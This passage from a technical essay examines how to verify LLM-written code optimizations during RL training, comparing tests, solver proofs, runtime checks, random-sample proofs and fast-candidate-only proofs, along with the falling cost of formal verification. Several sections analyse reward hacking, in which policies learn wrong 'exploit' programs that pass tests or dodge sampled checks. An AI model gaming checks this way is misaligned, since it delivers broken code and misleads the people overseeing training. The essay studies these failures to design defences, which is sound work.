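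Avoiding instructions that the checker doesn't support can also make kernels slower. LARK rejects kernels that use certain asynchronous instructions, which NVIDIA's cuBLAS library uses for batched matrix multiplication. On this task, Zhang and colleagues measured cuBLAS as 1.3 times as fast as their PTX kernel and 2.3 times as fast as their CUDA kernel. The missing instructions probably explain at most the factor of 1.3, since the PTX kernel didn't use them either. The PTX kernel was faster than the vendor version on 11 of the 14 tasks that had one.

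### Cheap checks first

Tests save time if they reject enough candidates before the solver sees them. If a test run takes time c_t, a solver check takes c_s on average and the tests reject a share p of the candidates, running the tests first pays off when

c_t < p × c_s

If testing a candidate takes 0.1 seconds and the solver takes 3.95 seconds on average, running the tests first saves time overall as long as they reject more than about 2.5% of candidates. In *LLM-Vectorizer*, tests rejected 24 of 149 loops (16%), and Alive2 then refuted another 37.

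The tests can save less solver time than the number of rejections suggests. Suppose they reject half of the 512 candidates, but the solver would have needed only a second for each of those. The 26 timeouts remain, so the solver's total time falls by only about an eighth, and the slowest check still takes 60 seconds. The rejected candidates could plausibly be this quick to check because an obvious mistake often gives the solver an easy counterexample, whereas a proof has to cover every input.

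Agents could then try to prove equivalence for the candidates that the solver leaves undecided. At LARK's price of $58 per attempt, 26 undecided kernels would add about $1,500 per step, or $1.5 million over 1,000 steps. With little extra computation, a harness can save some work by storing verdicts to avoid checking the same candidate twice, and by recognising exact copies of the reference without calling the solver.

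### Checks while the program runs

A compiler can also use undecided code and check it during execution. Chain of Verification (CoV), which researchers from Yonsei University and Samsung presented at the compiler conference CGO in February 2026, works this way. It takes loops that a language model has vectorized and puts them through four stages:

1. A static check rejects code with invalid syntax.
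2. The compiler runs the code and compares a checksum of its results with the original's.
3. Alive2 or a similar tool tries to prove equivalence.
4. If the proof attempt is inconclusive, CoV adds code that verifies the loop while the program runs.

CoV is implemented in LLVM. On 151 small loops from TSVC, a benchmark for vectorizing compilers, it increased the share of vectorized loops by 13.9% over LLVM's own vectorizer and 10.6% over GCC's, which matches 21 and 16 loops. It also vectorized loops in three realistic applications that the compilers' standard optimization had missed. These results count vectorized loops, so they don't show how much time the programs saved once the time spent on checks is included.

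That overhead could be considerable. Suppose the original loop takes 8 milliseconds, the vectorized one takes 2, and the check runs both and compares their results. Running them one after the other takes 10 milliseconds, longer than the original alone. If other cores run the original in the background, the program can continue after 2 milliseconds, but a loop that runs continuously needs four extra cores to keep up. The program also has to wait for the result of the check before it does anything irreversible, such as sending data. CoV runs checks in parallel and in batches to reduce this overhead.

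Some checks take much less computation because they test a condition instead of a result. The proofs in *LLM-Vectorizer* assumed that arrays don't overlap and that the number of iterations is a multiple of the number processed at once. A program can test both conditions in a few instructions and run the original loop if either fails. The proofs would then no longer need those two assumptions, but they would still cover only one iteration of the vectorized loop.

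Runtime checks protect the code's users better than they protect the reward. If a candidate is wrong only on inputs that training never uses, the check never fires and the candidate gets full credit. After deployment, the same check could catch the error and fall back to the original code. During training, a runtime check therefore amounts to another test, and the candidate's measured time should include the check's overhead.

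### Proving a random sample

A harness could also prove only a random share q of the candidates that pass the tests. Suppose 15 rollouts in a group are correct and run 1.2 times as fast as the reference, while the last one is an exploit that appears to run 10 times as fast. The solver always refutes the exploit when it checks it, and a refuted candidate scores −P. If training subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, it discourages the exploit on average only if

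(1 − q) × 10 − q × P < 1.2

or q > 8.8 / (10 + P). With no penalty, the harness would have to check more than 88% of candidates, which saves very little. With a penalty of 50, checking 15% is enough.

But a penalty that large also punishes honest mistakes. Suppose an honest rewrite runs 1.2 times as fast but has a 10% chance of an error that the tests miss. With q at 15% and a penalty of 50, its average reward is about 0.43. A copy of the reference scores 1, so training would favour copying.

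Standard GRPO limits the effect of a penalty because it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. In a group of 16 with one exploit and 15 equal scores, the exploit's advantage is about +3.9 if it escapes the check and −3.9 if the solver refutes it, whatever the size of the penalty. The harness would therefore have to check more than half of the candidates to make the exploit's expected advantage negative.

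A safer approach is to update the policy only on candidates that the harness has checked, so an unchecked exploit gets no reward at any sampling rate. But if the harness checks 10% of the groups, the policy learns from only 10% of its rollouts. This is worthwhile only if generating a candidate takes much less compute than proving it correct. The harness must also choose the sample at random. If it favoured short programs because they take less compute to prove, the policy could avoid the solver by writing longer ones.

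### Proving only the fastest candidates

Checking only the fastest candidate in each group of 16 would cut the number of proofs from 512 to 32, plus one more each time a candidate fails. But a wrong candidate can still earn a reward if a correct one is faster. Suppose a group of four has speedups of 2.0, 1.8, 1.1 and 1.1, and only the second is wrong. The harness proves the first correct and stops. The mean speedup is 1.5, so training reinforces the wrong candidate at 1.8 and discourages the two correct ones at 1.1.

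The harness can prevent this by checking every candidate whose score is above the group's mean. If it refutes one, it sets that score to zero, recalculates the mean and continues until every candidate above the mean has a proof. Training then reinforces only proved candidates, just as it would if the harness checked them all. Unchecked wrong candidates keep their scores, so training discourages them less than it should.

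How much this saves depends on the group. In the example, refuting the second candidate lowers the mean to 1.05, so the harness also has to check the other two and saves nothing. If the speedups were 2.0, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 and the first candidate were correct, one proof would be enough.

Another option is to train with tests and prove only the programs that will be used. The proof can cost little compared with what the program saves. If a kernel saves 1% of the time of 1,000 GPUs that cost $2 per hour each, it saves $20 an hour and covers the cost of a $73 proof in less than four hours. The proof protects users, but it comes too late to change the policy's rewards. If the policy has learned to write wrong code that passes the tests, many of its fastest programs will fail the final check.

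### The falling cost of formal verification

Formal verification used to take years of expert work. The best-known example is the verification of seL4, a small operating system kernel, which took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C (*AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale*, 2025). Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that language models would change these economics, because a proof checker rejects any invalid proof and the model can try again.

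In October 2026, Anthropic and the formal-methods company Theorem reported a much larger project. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The formal specifications came from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on many generated inputs. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts the total at about 180 million lines of Rocq, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 machine instructions. Claude also found and fixed hundreds of bugs that the fuzz tests had missed.

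The seL4 proof shows that the kernel does what its specification says, while the library proofs show that 239 test programs finish without crashes, memory errors or failed assertions (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points*, 2026). These proofs cover inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. A proof of this kind could catch a candidate that writes past the end of an array, but a function that immediately returns 0 would pass.

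The method could probably be adapted to equivalence checking. A test program could run the reference and the candidate on the same input and assert that their results match. Proving that this assertion never fails would show that the two agree on every input within the size limit. Because each proof takes hundreds of thousands of lines, this would suit finished programs better than rollouts.

Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026). A community effort to do the same had been running since 2024. *lf-lean*, a project by the company Theorem to translate code from Rocq to Lean, reports a 350-fold speedup over manual verification. People define once how to generate a specification for each task, so their work doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

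*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck becomes writing specifications and choosing the right models and assumptions. This is less of a problem in code optimization because the reference program supplies most of the specification, but people still have to decide which inputs to allow and how to treat rounding.
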